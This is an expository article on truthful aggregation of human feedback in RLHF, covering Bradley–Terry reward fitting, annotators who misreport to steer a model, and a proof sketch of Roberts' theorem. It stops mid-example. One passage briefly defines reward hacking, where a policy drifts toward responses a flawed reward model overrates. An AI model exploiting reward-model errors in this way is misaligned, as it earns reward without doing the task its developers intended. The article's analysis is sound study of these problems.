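# Truthful Aggregation of Human Feedback on AI Outputs: Does Roberts' Theorem Force Weighted-Utilitarian Rules?

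## Several annotators, one model: the setting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers show annotators pairs of responses, record which response each annotator prefers, and adjust the model to produce more of what annotators like. An annotator can be a single person or a group with a shared view, such as one of several hospitals that train a model together. Annotators often disagree, so to train a single model, the developer has to combine their judgments at some stage.

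That gives an annotator who cares about the result a reason to exaggerate whenever doing so would move the model further in their favoured direction than an honest answer would. Economists have studied such situations for more than half a century in mechanism design, the design of rules for joint decisions among people whose preferences are private and who may lie about them. One of the field's central results is a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. With payments and unrestricted preferences over at least three outcomes, the only deterministic rules that leave nobody a reason to lie are those that maximize a weighted sum of people's values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. Whether the theorem applies to training an AI model depends on several details, starting with what annotators report.

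### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on feedback starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because its developers have trained it on good answers that people wrote. Developers then ask annotators to compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or politeness, where no single answer is correct.

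Next, the developer fits a *reward model*: a function r that gives every response to a prompt a single number, its reward. In practice this is often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one numerical output. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For two responses x and y to the same prompt, it sets

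P(annotator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for x gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

In the last stage the developer trains the model against the reward. At this point it helps to view the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

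average reward of its responses − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when the two are the same. The developer sets τ, a positive number. The KL penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking.

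The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ). Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1. That response ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when τ = 0.1. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work on disagreement among annotators, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. A manipulator benefits for the same reason, since a small shift in the fitted reward can cause a large shift in behaviour.

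Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this method still relies on an implicit reward and has the same problem of whose preferences count.

### What a comparison reveals about strength of preference

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into numerical rewards, but its formula uses only the differences between them. If annotators choose x over y 73% of the time, the fitted reward for x is 1 higher than for y; if they choose x 98% of the time, it is about 4 higher. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the level of any annotator's reward, so that level does not measure how much the annotator cares.

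The differences also measure how consistently people choose, which is a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone prefers the improved response in both cases, so the model assigns the two improvements about the same size. Most datasets do not even show how often people prefer one response to another, since they typically record one comparison per pair.

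To elicit strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with a mean squared error about 56% lower than a model trained on choices alone. Part of this advantage is expected, because the test used the same kind of label that the better model was trained on. Still, the amounts evidently carry information that the choices lack. The annotators paid nothing, so the experiment shows that people can state such amounts, but not whether they would state them honestly with something at stake.

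Pooling several annotators adds a further distortion. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a single Bradley–Terry fit as treating differences between people as noise around one agreed ranking. Suppose four annotators compare x and y, and each chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a personal reward function. Three value x at 1 more than y, and the fourth values y at 4 more than x. The three each choose x 73% of the time and the fourth chooses it 2% of the time, which averages to 55%. A single fit therefore ranks x above y by about 0.2, although the sum of the four annotators' values favours y by 1.

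The problem arises because the curve in the formula flattens out for strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in total value, unless choice probability is a linear function of the reward difference. Similarly, an even split may come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong and opposite views. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preference types in the population. A rule that adds up people's values needs this kind of information, and one comparison per annotator does not provide it.

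### Outcomes, valuations and rules

Mechanism design describes a joint decision with a handful of terms, and each of them has a counterpart in the training pipeline.

An *outcome* is whatever the aggregation selects, which could be a response, a reward model or a complete policy. A company choosing among three finished versions of its chatbot has three possible outcomes. A *valuation* is the number an annotator attaches to each outcome, such as 9 for one version and 5 for another. When the outcomes are policies, *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotator's valuation as the average reward, by that annotator's own standards, of the responses the policy generates. If a policy gives a response worth 10 to the annotator 70% of the time and a response worth 0 otherwise, the annotator's valuation of it is 7. The annotators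 in that paper are groups with similar aims, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city, that split the cost of a shared model.

An *aggregation rule*, which economists call a social choice function, maps all annotators' reports to one outcome. One such rule adds up the reported valuations and picks the outcome with the largest sum. Another picks whatever annotator 2 likes best. A developer who, knowingly or not, fits a single model to everyone's pooled comparisons is also using an aggregation rule.

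A rule is *strategyproof*, or truthful, if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority vote between two responses is the standard example, because voting for the response one likes less can only help that response win. The requirement is strict because honesty must remain the best choice even when others lie or make mistakes. It also means annotators don't have to guess what others will report. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, objects to strategic voting partly because each voter's best lie depends closely on what everybody else does.

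The definition needs a small adjustment when the reports are comparisons, because under the Bradley–Terry model even an honest annotator sometimes picks the response with the lower reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares averages. It calls a training method strategyproof if annotators do at least as well, on average, by choosing according to their true reward function as by choosing according to any other. In a weaker version, a method is *ε-strategyproof* if no annotator can gain more than ε by misreporting. With ε = 0.5, for example, an annotator who gets 5 by reporting honestly can get at most 5.5 by misreporting.

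If money changes hands, an annotator's gain depends on the payment as well as the outcome. The usual assumption is *quasi-linear utility*, which means that an annotator's utility is their valuation of the outcome minus the money they pay. An annotator who values the chosen policy at 9 and pays 3 has a utility of 6. A negative payment means that the annotator receives money. For Nisan, money measures how much a person prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking alone can't do. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it implies that an extra dollar is worth the same to an annotator whichever outcome wins. According to the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments*, it also makes utilities comparable across people.

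Payments can remove the incentive to exaggerate, as an auction shows. If a seller gives an item away to whoever reports the highest value for it, everyone has reason to exaggerate. If the winner must instead pay the second-highest report, a bidder's own report affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Exaggerating can then win them an item they would otherwise lose, but only at a price above their true value.

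### Three annotators and one lie

Suppose a developer has three candidate policies, A, B and C, and asks three annotators to report a value for each. The developer picks the policy with the largest sum of reported values and charges the annotators nothing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true values | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Annotator 2, true values | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Annotator 3, true values | 2 | 3 | 4 |
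| Sum of honest reports | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Annotator 1, false report | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with the false report | 15 | 11 | 9 |

With honest reports, C wins as a compromise. Annotators 1 and 2 each have a favourite other than C, but both find C acceptable. If annotator 1 instead reports (13, 0, 0) and the other two stay honest, A wins with 15, and annotator 1's true value rises from 5 to 9. Annotator 2 drops from 5 to 0 and annotator 3 from 4 to 2, so the true total falls from 14 to 11.

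Annotator 1 lies by overstating the value of A and hiding that C would have been acceptable. Hiding the value of C is not enough on its own, since a report of (9, 0, 0) leaves A and B tied at 11, and B is worth nothing to annotator 1. But a report of (10, 0, 0) makes A win, so capping every reported value at 10 would not protect the developer. Sun and colleagues introduce their own problem with the same sort of lie, in which a group reports more polarized preferences than it has and gets a model it likes better, but leaves the groups as a whole worse off.

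Annotator 2 can also gain by lying. If the others are honest, reporting (0, 13, 0) makes B win and raises annotator 2's value from 5 to 8. If annotators 1 and 2 both send their false reports, the sums become 15, 16 and 4. B wins, and annotator 1 gets 0 instead of the 5 they would have had if everyone had been honest. Only annotator 3 has no reason to lie when the others are honest, because their favourite wins anyway.

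The developer cannot detect the lie from the reported numbers, because an annotator whose true values were (13, 0, 0) would send the same ones, and then A really would have the largest total. A hospital that sincerely believes A is best for its patients has the same incentive to misreport as a lobbyist. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists strategic annotation, along with habit and fatigue, among the reasons observed choices may differ from real preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing training methods are also open to manipulation.

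So the rule itself has to remove the incentive to lie. One option is to let annotator 3 decide alone, which removes the incentive but ignores the other two annotators. Another is to keep the sum and add payments that charge annotator 1 for the harm that a switch from C to A does to the others. By their reports, that harm is 7, more than the 4 that annotator 1 would gain. Both options fit Roberts' formula, since letting annotator 3 decide amounts to a weighted sum in which the other two have weight zero. Must every rule that removes the incentive to lie be a weighted sum?

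## Specifying the pipeline and finding where it rewards lying

Before asking whether Roberts' theorem covers a pipeline, or whether an annotator could gain by lying, a designer has to specify what annotators report, what the aggregation selects, what annotators want from the result, and whether money depends on their reports. Researchers specify these differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether RLHF rewards lying.

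### Four things to write down

In most pipelines, the developer decides which pairs of responses each annotator compares, so annotators control only their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore treat a lie as answering every comparison according to a made-up reward function. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) mostly leave out the comparisons and let annotators submit a complete reward function. What annotators submit limits how they can lie. Those who submit numbers can inflate them, as annotator 1 did with policy A, while those who submit rankings can only change the order.

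Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the policy as the outcome, because people care more about what a model does than about the estimates behind it. The designer also has to decide whether the policy always gives the highest-scoring response or gives several responses with different probabilities, because the incentive to lie can depend on this choice alone.

Roberts' theorem needs at least three outcomes. A chatbot can produce far more responses than that, but a reward model may not distinguish them all, because it scores each response only through an internal representation, a list of numbers computed from the text. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features and three responses. The first response has only feature one, the second has only feature two, and the third has both. A reward model that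 uses only feature one must give the first and third responses the same reward, so the aggregation treats them as a single alternative. A richer representation separates them, but it can also reveal disagreements that no single score can express, such as majorities that prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

The usual measure of what annotators want is the average reward of the policy's responses. This suits people who will use the model, but it is much less suitable for people who label data for a living and never use the product.

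A payment in the theorem's sense is money that changes with the annotator's report, like the charge of 7 that would have stopped annotator 1 from switching the outcome from C to A. A flat wage doesn't count because the annotator receives the same amount for a true answer as for a false one, so it cancels out when they compare the two. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments that depend on the report impractical in many real applications.

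Two cases show how much the four answers can differ: a crowdworker on a flat wage, and Sun and colleagues' hypothetical group of hospitals that train one model together.

| | Crowdworker | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Choices on pairs that the developer assigns | Comparisons by their own staff, or a reward model that they built from them |
| Outcome | A policy that mostly strangers will use | A policy that each hospital will use every day |
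| Wants | To finish quickly and keep getting work | Responses that suit its own patients and procedures |
| Money | The same wage whatever the answers | Shares of the cost, which can depend on the reports |

The crowdworker has little reason to steer the model, because one person among hundreds barely affects it. Boredom and haste are likelier problems, and developers can reduce both with test questions. Each hospital supplies a large share of the data, has a lasting interest in the result and employs people who can work out how the developer combines the reports. Mechanism design is mainly useful for cases like this. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers fall in between. They use the product, and as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, developers can't hold anonymous users to a contract or screen them with test questions.

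### Do annotators act strategically?

There is little direct evidence on people who annotate chatbot responses, but studies of related tasks fit the contrast fairly well. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI system's suggested labels for tables of emissions data. They had a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference to label quality.

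People behave differently when they care how the AI will act. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI were less willing to accept unfair offers, so they gave up money to teach it fairness. The study included five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a news release from WashU, the researchers' university.

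Users of recommendation systems also behave strategically. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a custom music player, after which nearly half of the participants reported gaming real recommendation systems. Some ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it. These users shape their own recommendations, so they benefit from strategy far more directly than one annotator among many would. The experiments make strategic annotation plausible wherever annotators have a stake, but none of them showed annotators misstating preferences between chatbot responses to steer a shared model.

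A more basic objection is that many annotators have no settled preference to misreport. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, they found 683 such pairs of ratings, and about 20% differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

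These inconsistencies don't average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

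The objection matters for the definition of truthfulness because strategyproofness compares false reports with an honest one, and someone who would give the same greeting a 10 or a 100 has no honest report. A truthful rule can't repair such data. But the objection is much weaker for a hospital with firm requirements, and annotators like that have the most to gain from lying. Consistency checks won't expose them if they lie carefully, because their false reports will be consistent.

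### Burying a rival response

If annotators know what they want and care about the result, ordinary training gives them a reason to lie. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry reward is in effect holding an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which a response wins against the others. In the equivalent voting rule, each voter gives every candidate one point for each rival ranked below it. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

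The proof assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally often, has unlimited data and can give each response any reward. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards, because without it a response that loses every comparison would get a reward of minus infinity. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction for the penalty. Otherwise, the developer could improve the fit by raising or lowering that response's reward. The predicted average rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often in the data must have a higher reward.

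In this example, five annotators compare three responses, A, B and C. Three rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, A second and C last. All five answer comparisons without noise.

| Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two report B, then C, then A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

With honest reports, A wins. If the two annotators who prefer B falsely report preferring C to A, A loses two points and B wins. Voting theorists call this *burying*. The two annotators still answer honestly when comparing A with B, and three of the five still choose A there, but the fitted reward for B moves from about 0.4 below A's to about 0.3 above it.

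If only one of the two lied, A and B would tie at 7, so the two must act together or be a single group with two votes. The other three could retaliate by placing B last. A would then get 6 points, B 4 and C 5, putting C, the response everyone likes least, one point behind the winner.

Even with honest reports, the Borda count is not a weighted-utilitarian rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs that information badly. The Borda count favours leaving it out, although including it would produce more total value. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by total value from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

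### Lying about a feature

A developer can avoid the Borda count by estimating each annotator's reward function separately and then adding the estimates. This still rewards lying, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show with an example in which rewards are linear, meaning that each response has known features and an annotator's valuation is a weighted sum of those features.

The two features are detail and warmth. Annotator 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). A balanced response has features (1/2, 1/2), and a dry one has (3/4, 0). The balanced response is worth 1/2 to each annotator, or 1 in total. The dry one is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2. A developer who maximizes the sum therefore picks the balanced response.

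Annotator 1 then answers comparisons as if their weights were (1, −1), treating warmth as a fault. The balanced response now appears to be worth 0 to annotator 1, so its total falls to 1/2, and the dry response wins because its total is still 3/4. Annotator 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and annotator 2 gets nothing. More data would not help the developer, because the example already assumes a perfect estimate of every reported weight.

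The example targets Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximizes a cautious estimate of the annotators' total value. The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to make the worst-off annotator as well off as possible. Suppose annotator 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2) instead. The balanced response is worth 1/2 to both annotators, while the dry one is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and 3/8 to annotator 2, so MaxMin-RLHF picks the balanced one. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the balanced response appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method switches to the dry response, which annotator 1 prefers.

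How much damage can one liar do? Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under Pessimistic Social Welfare a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the value. Their construction uses a third feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version with eleven annotators:

- Ten annotators care only about the first feature, with weight 1. The eleventh cares only about the second, also with weight 1.
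- One response has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else, so it is worth about 10 in total.
- The other response has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third, so it is worth 0.01 in total.

If the eleventh annotator claims a weight of 10 on the third feature and none on the others, the second response seems to be worth 9.9995 and the first 9.999, so the second wins. The true total falls from about 10 to 0.01, and the eleventh annotator gains 0.01 by lying.

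Real responses will seldom line up so badly. The liar also has to claim a weight ten times as large as anyone else's, but this is easy to do. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator with a weight of 10 picks the response with one more unit of the feature over 99.99% of the time, so the liar only has to pick it every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method to limit what annotators can gain by lying.

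### When pooled training does not reward lying

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They study the same pooled fit that produces the Borda count, and prove that it is strategyproof if annotators answer without noise. The results differ because of how the model uses the fitted rewards. In their setting, the deployed model repeatedly chooses between two responses, picking each with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula rather than always picking the one with the higher reward.

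Their proof again uses the fact that the best fit matches averages in the data. If rewards are linear, an annotator's average valuation of the model's choices depends only on how much of each feature those choices contain, and the best fit reproduces the amounts in the annotators' own choices. So every annotator values the trained model exactly as much as a lottery that, for each comparison, draws one of the people who labeled it and follows that person's choice. If each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every comparison, the lottery is a random dictatorship, which draws one annotator with fixed probabilities and follows their preference. If the shares vary, it is a form of what economists call voting by issues, which here means that each comparison has its own vote.

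Nobody can gain by lying in this lottery. A false answer changes the outcome only if the liar is drawn, and then they get the response they like less.

In the burying example, suppose that the two annotators who prefer B value it at 2, A at 1 and C at 0, and that each pair of responses comes up equally often.

| | Honest reports | The two bury A |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks B over A | 40% | 58% |
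| Model picks A over C | 100% | 78% |
| Model picks B over C | 100% | 82% |
| Average value to each of the two | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Value if the model always gives the top-scoring response | 1 | 2 |

The data, the fit and the lie are the same as before. Burying still makes the model pick B over A more often. But the model now also picks C, which the two like least, about a fifth of the time when C is available, and they lose more from this than they gain from the extra picks of B. The lottery would give them the same 1.33 with different splits, picking B over A 40% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C always. If the model always gives the top-scoring response, C never appears, so praising it does the two no harm.

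Noise brings back a small incentive to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest annotator who values one response 1 unit more than another picks it only 73% of the time, and would do better by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noise, annotators always gain by exaggerating, and gain more the more they exaggerate. If ten annotators have equal shares of the labels, one who always chooses the preferred response raises its probability by 2.7 percentage points, a gain of 0.027 units of value. The gain can never exceed about 0.28 times the annotator's share of the labels, because annotators with a strong preference already choose the preferred response almost every time, and those with a weak preference benefit little from making it more probable. Annotators also never gain by choosing the response they like less, so this sort of exaggeration is much milder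 than burying.

The result depends on conditions that real pipelines may not meet. The comparisons in training must have the same distribution as the choices the model faces after deployment. Rewards must be linear in fixed features. The trained model meets this condition exactly if the developer freezes the representation and trains only a final linear layer. Finally, the model must choose each option with its fitted probability, but RLHF usually then trains a policy to earn a high reward.

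The strength of the KL penalty, τ, determines how far that last stage departs from the fitted probabilities. For two responses that start out equally likely, τ = 1 reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly, whereas τ = 0.1 comes much closer to always choosing the top-scoring response. At τ = 0.1, annotators can again gain by burying. If A, B and C start out equally likely, the two annotators' lie raises the probability of B from about 2% to about 95%.

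## What Roberts' theorem says and why it holds

Fitting one reward to pooled comparisons can reward burying, and adding up separately estimated rewards can reward lying about a feature. If the developer can charge or pay annotators according to their reports, Roberts' theorem identifies the rules that reward no lie at all. It has five conditions:

1. There are finitely many outcomes, and at least three of them are attainable, meaning that each wins for some set of reports.
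2. Any assignment of real numbers to the outcomes is a possible valuation.
3. Every annotator has quasi-linear utility (valuation minus payment).
4. The rule is deterministic, so the same reports always lead to the same outcome.
5. With suitable payments, the rule is strategyproof (in other words, honesty is a dominant strategy).

Under these conditions there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a fixed bonus c(a) for each outcome a, such that the winner is always an attainable outcome with the largest value of

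w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + c(a).

Here vᵢ(a) is the value annotator i reports for a. No weight is negative, and at least one is positive. The weights and bonuses don't depend on the reports, and a bonus can be negative. Economists call such a rule an *affine maximizer*. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2018) describes Roberts' theorem as the counterpart, for decisions with money, of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which allows only dictatorships when there is no money.

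In proving the theorem, it is easy to find payments that make an affine maximizer truthful, but much harder to show that no other rule can be truthful.

### The payments

Let a be the winning outcome. Every annotator i with a positive weight pays

hᵢ − (1/wᵢ) × [the sum of wⱼvⱼ(a) over the other annotators j, plus c(a)],

where hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the other annotators' reports. An honest annotator's utility is vᵢ(a) minus this payment, which works out as

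(1/wᵢ) × [the sum of wⱼvⱼ(a) over all annotators, plus c(a)] − hᵢ.

The bracket now holds the total that the rule maximizes, so if annotator i reports honestly, the rule picks the outcome with the largest total. A lie cannot increase this total or change hᵢ, so annotator i never gains by lying. Mishra and Sen point out that no other payments would work, except those that use a different hᵢ.

A common choice for hᵢ is the Clarke pivot rule. With equal weights and no bonuses, it sets hᵢ to the largest total value the other annotators could get from any outcome, so each annotator pays the amount the others lose because of that annotator's report. *Mechanisms with Payments* shows that under this rule nobody receives money, and nobody has negative utility if all valuations are at least zero.

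In the example with three candidate policies, annotator 1 values A, B and C at 9, 0 and 5, annotator 2 at 0, 8 and 5, and annotator 3 at 2, 3 and 4. To find annotator 1's payment, add up the values of the other two, which gives 2 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C. The best they could get is 11. If C wins they get 9, so annotator 1 pays 2. If A wins they get 2, so annotator 1 pays 9. The same calculation gives a price list for each annotator:

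| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When everyone reports honestly, C wins, and annotator 1 pays 2 for a policy worth 5, which leaves 5 − 2 = 3. The false report (13, 0, 0) still makes A win, but annotator 1 then pays 9 for a policy worth 9 and is left with 0. Annotator 2 is also left with 3 by reporting honestly and 0 by making B win. Annotator 3 pays nothing for C and keeps the full 4.

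At these prices, C is the best choice for all three annotators, even though each has a different price list. According to *Mechanisms with Payments*, in every truthful mechanism the other annotators' reports determine the prices an annotator faces, and the winning outcome is everyone's best choice at their own prices. So few rules are truthful because it is hard to find price lists that always make the same outcome best for everyone.

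Weights change both the winner and the prices. If annotator 1 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, the totals are 20 for A, 11 for B and 19 for C, so A wins. The formula divides annotator 1's payment by 2, so doubling an annotator's weight halves the price of overriding the others. The others' best total is still 11 and they get 2 from A, so annotator 1 pays (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 and is left with 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Annotator 1 could steer the choice to C and pay only 1, but would then be left with 5 − 1 = 4.

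A bonus also affects the prices. Suppose the weights are equal again, but the developer gives B a bonus of 4 because it is cheaper to run. B wins with 15 to C's 14. If the Clarke pivot rule counts the bonus along with the other annotators' values, annotator 2 pays 4 for B and is left with a net value of 4. Under C, annotator 2 would have paid 2 and been left with 3.

Annotators with weight zero need separate treatment, since the formula would divide by zero. They can pay nothing as long as their reports never affect the outcome, even in a tie. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, give an example where such a report does affect ties. Annotator 1 decides alone, but if annotator 1 has several favourites, the rule picks the one that annotator 2 likes least. This rule is an affine maximizer with weights 1 and 0, yet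 annotator 2 has a reason to lie. Roberts had stated that every affine maximizer can be truthful, so his result needs a small correction. Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, forbids annotators with weight zero from breaking ties. Carbajal and colleagues allow it if the tie-breaking rule is itself truthful.

### Why no other rule works

Dobzinski and Nisan (2009), in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts' proof somewhat "magical". Several economists and computer scientists have since found simpler proofs. The one by Carbajal and colleagues starts with a single annotator and goes on to derive the weights.

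**Truthfulness limits how the winner can change.** Hold everyone else's reports fixed. An annotator's payment can then depend only on which outcome wins, because if two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, the annotator would always send the cheaper one. So each outcome a has a price p(a). Suppose a wins when the annotator's true values are v, and b wins when they are v′. Honesty is the best choice in both cases, so

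v(a) − p(a) ≥ v(b) − p(b) and v′(b) − p(b) ≥ v′(a) − p(a).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the prices and leaves v(a) − v(b) ≥ v′(a) − v′(b). So a change in one annotator's values can switch the winner from a to b only if it does not increase how much the annotator values a relative to b.

Suppose that a wins, and then every annotator's value for a rises by more than their value for any other outcome. If the annotators switch to their new values one at a time, no switch can replace a with another outcome, so a still wins at the end. Roberts called this property *positive association of differences*.

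**Only the two outcomes in question matter.** Suppose a wins at one set of valuations, and at a second set every annotator has a larger lead for a over b. Then b cannot win at the second set. If it did, we could construct a third set in which every annotator's lead for a over b lies between their two earlier leads, and all other outcomes are worth far less than before. Compared with the first set, a has gained on every other outcome, so a must win. Compared with the second set, b has gained on every other outcome, so b must also win, which is impossible because only one outcome can win.

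A contest between a and b therefore depends on one number per annotator, the lead of a over b. In the running example, A's leads over C are 4, −5 and −2. Such a list is a point in a space with one dimension per annotator. For any list, there are valuations that have those leads and make every other outcome so unattractive that only a or b can win. So the space splits into a region where a wins and a region where b wins, with ties possible on the boundary. Raising everyone's lead never moves a point out of a's region. The argument so far still allows the boundary to be curved.

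**A third outcome makes the boundary straight.** Take a list of leads at which a beats b, and another at which b beats a third outcome, c. Choose valuations that produce both lists and make every other outcome nearly worthless. Then a wins, because b loses to a and c loses to b. The leads of a over c are the sums of the two lists, so adding two winning lists gives another winning list.

The bonuses come from lists in which every annotator gives a the same lead over b. The lead at which a starts to beat b measures the head start that the rule gives one of them. The head start of a over c equals that of a over b plus that of b over c, so a fixed bonus for each outcome can account for all the head starts.

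After correcting for head starts, the winning region is the same for every pair. If a beats b at one list and b beats c at another, then a beats c at their sum. The second list can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the sum can be almost the same as the first list. Repeating this argument with other outcomes covers all pairs.

Two further facts make the boundary flat. The sum of two winning lists is a winning list, and so is half of any winning list, because if the half lost, doubling it back to the original would give a losing list. The midpoint between any two winning lists therefore also wins, so the winning region is convex. The losing region is its mirror image, so it is convex too. Two convex regions can fill the whole space only if the boundary between them is flat, which means a line for two annotators, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more.

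A flat boundary through zero consists of the lists of leads d₁, …, dₙ for which

w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ = 0.

The weights in the theorem are the numbers w₁, …, wₙ, which give the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They are the same for every pair because the region is the same for every pair. None can be negative, because then a large increase in that annotator's lead for a, with tiny increases in all the others, could make a lose. With equal weights, A's leads of 4, −5 and −2 over C add up to −3, so C wins. With weights 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 − 5 − 2 = 1, so A wins. Since the winner must pass this test against every rival, with the bonuses included, it has the largest weighted total.

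### Why two outcomes are not enough

With only two outcomes, nothing forces the boundary to be straight, and many rules other than weighted-utilitarian ones are truthful. Examples include majority vote and a developer's rule of replacing the current model only if every annotator prefers the new one.

Suppose a developer wants to limit the influence of extreme preferences and takes the square root of each annotator's lead before adding. Annotators 1 and 2 each prefer A to B by 1, and annotator 3 prefers B to A by 3. A plain sum would choose B, but the square roots give 1 + 1 − 1.73 = 0.27, so A wins.

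This rule is truthful if each annotator who changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the smallest lead that would have changed it. Given the other two reports, annotator 1 must report a lead of about 0.54 for A to win, and pays that amount for an improvement worth 1. Annotator 3 would have to report a lead of more than 4 for B to win, and would then pay 4 for an improvement worth only 3. Neither gains by exaggerating. Carbajal and colleagues show that the same payments work for a large class of rules in which a larger lead for an outcome always helps it.

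Now add a third policy, C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Annotator 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

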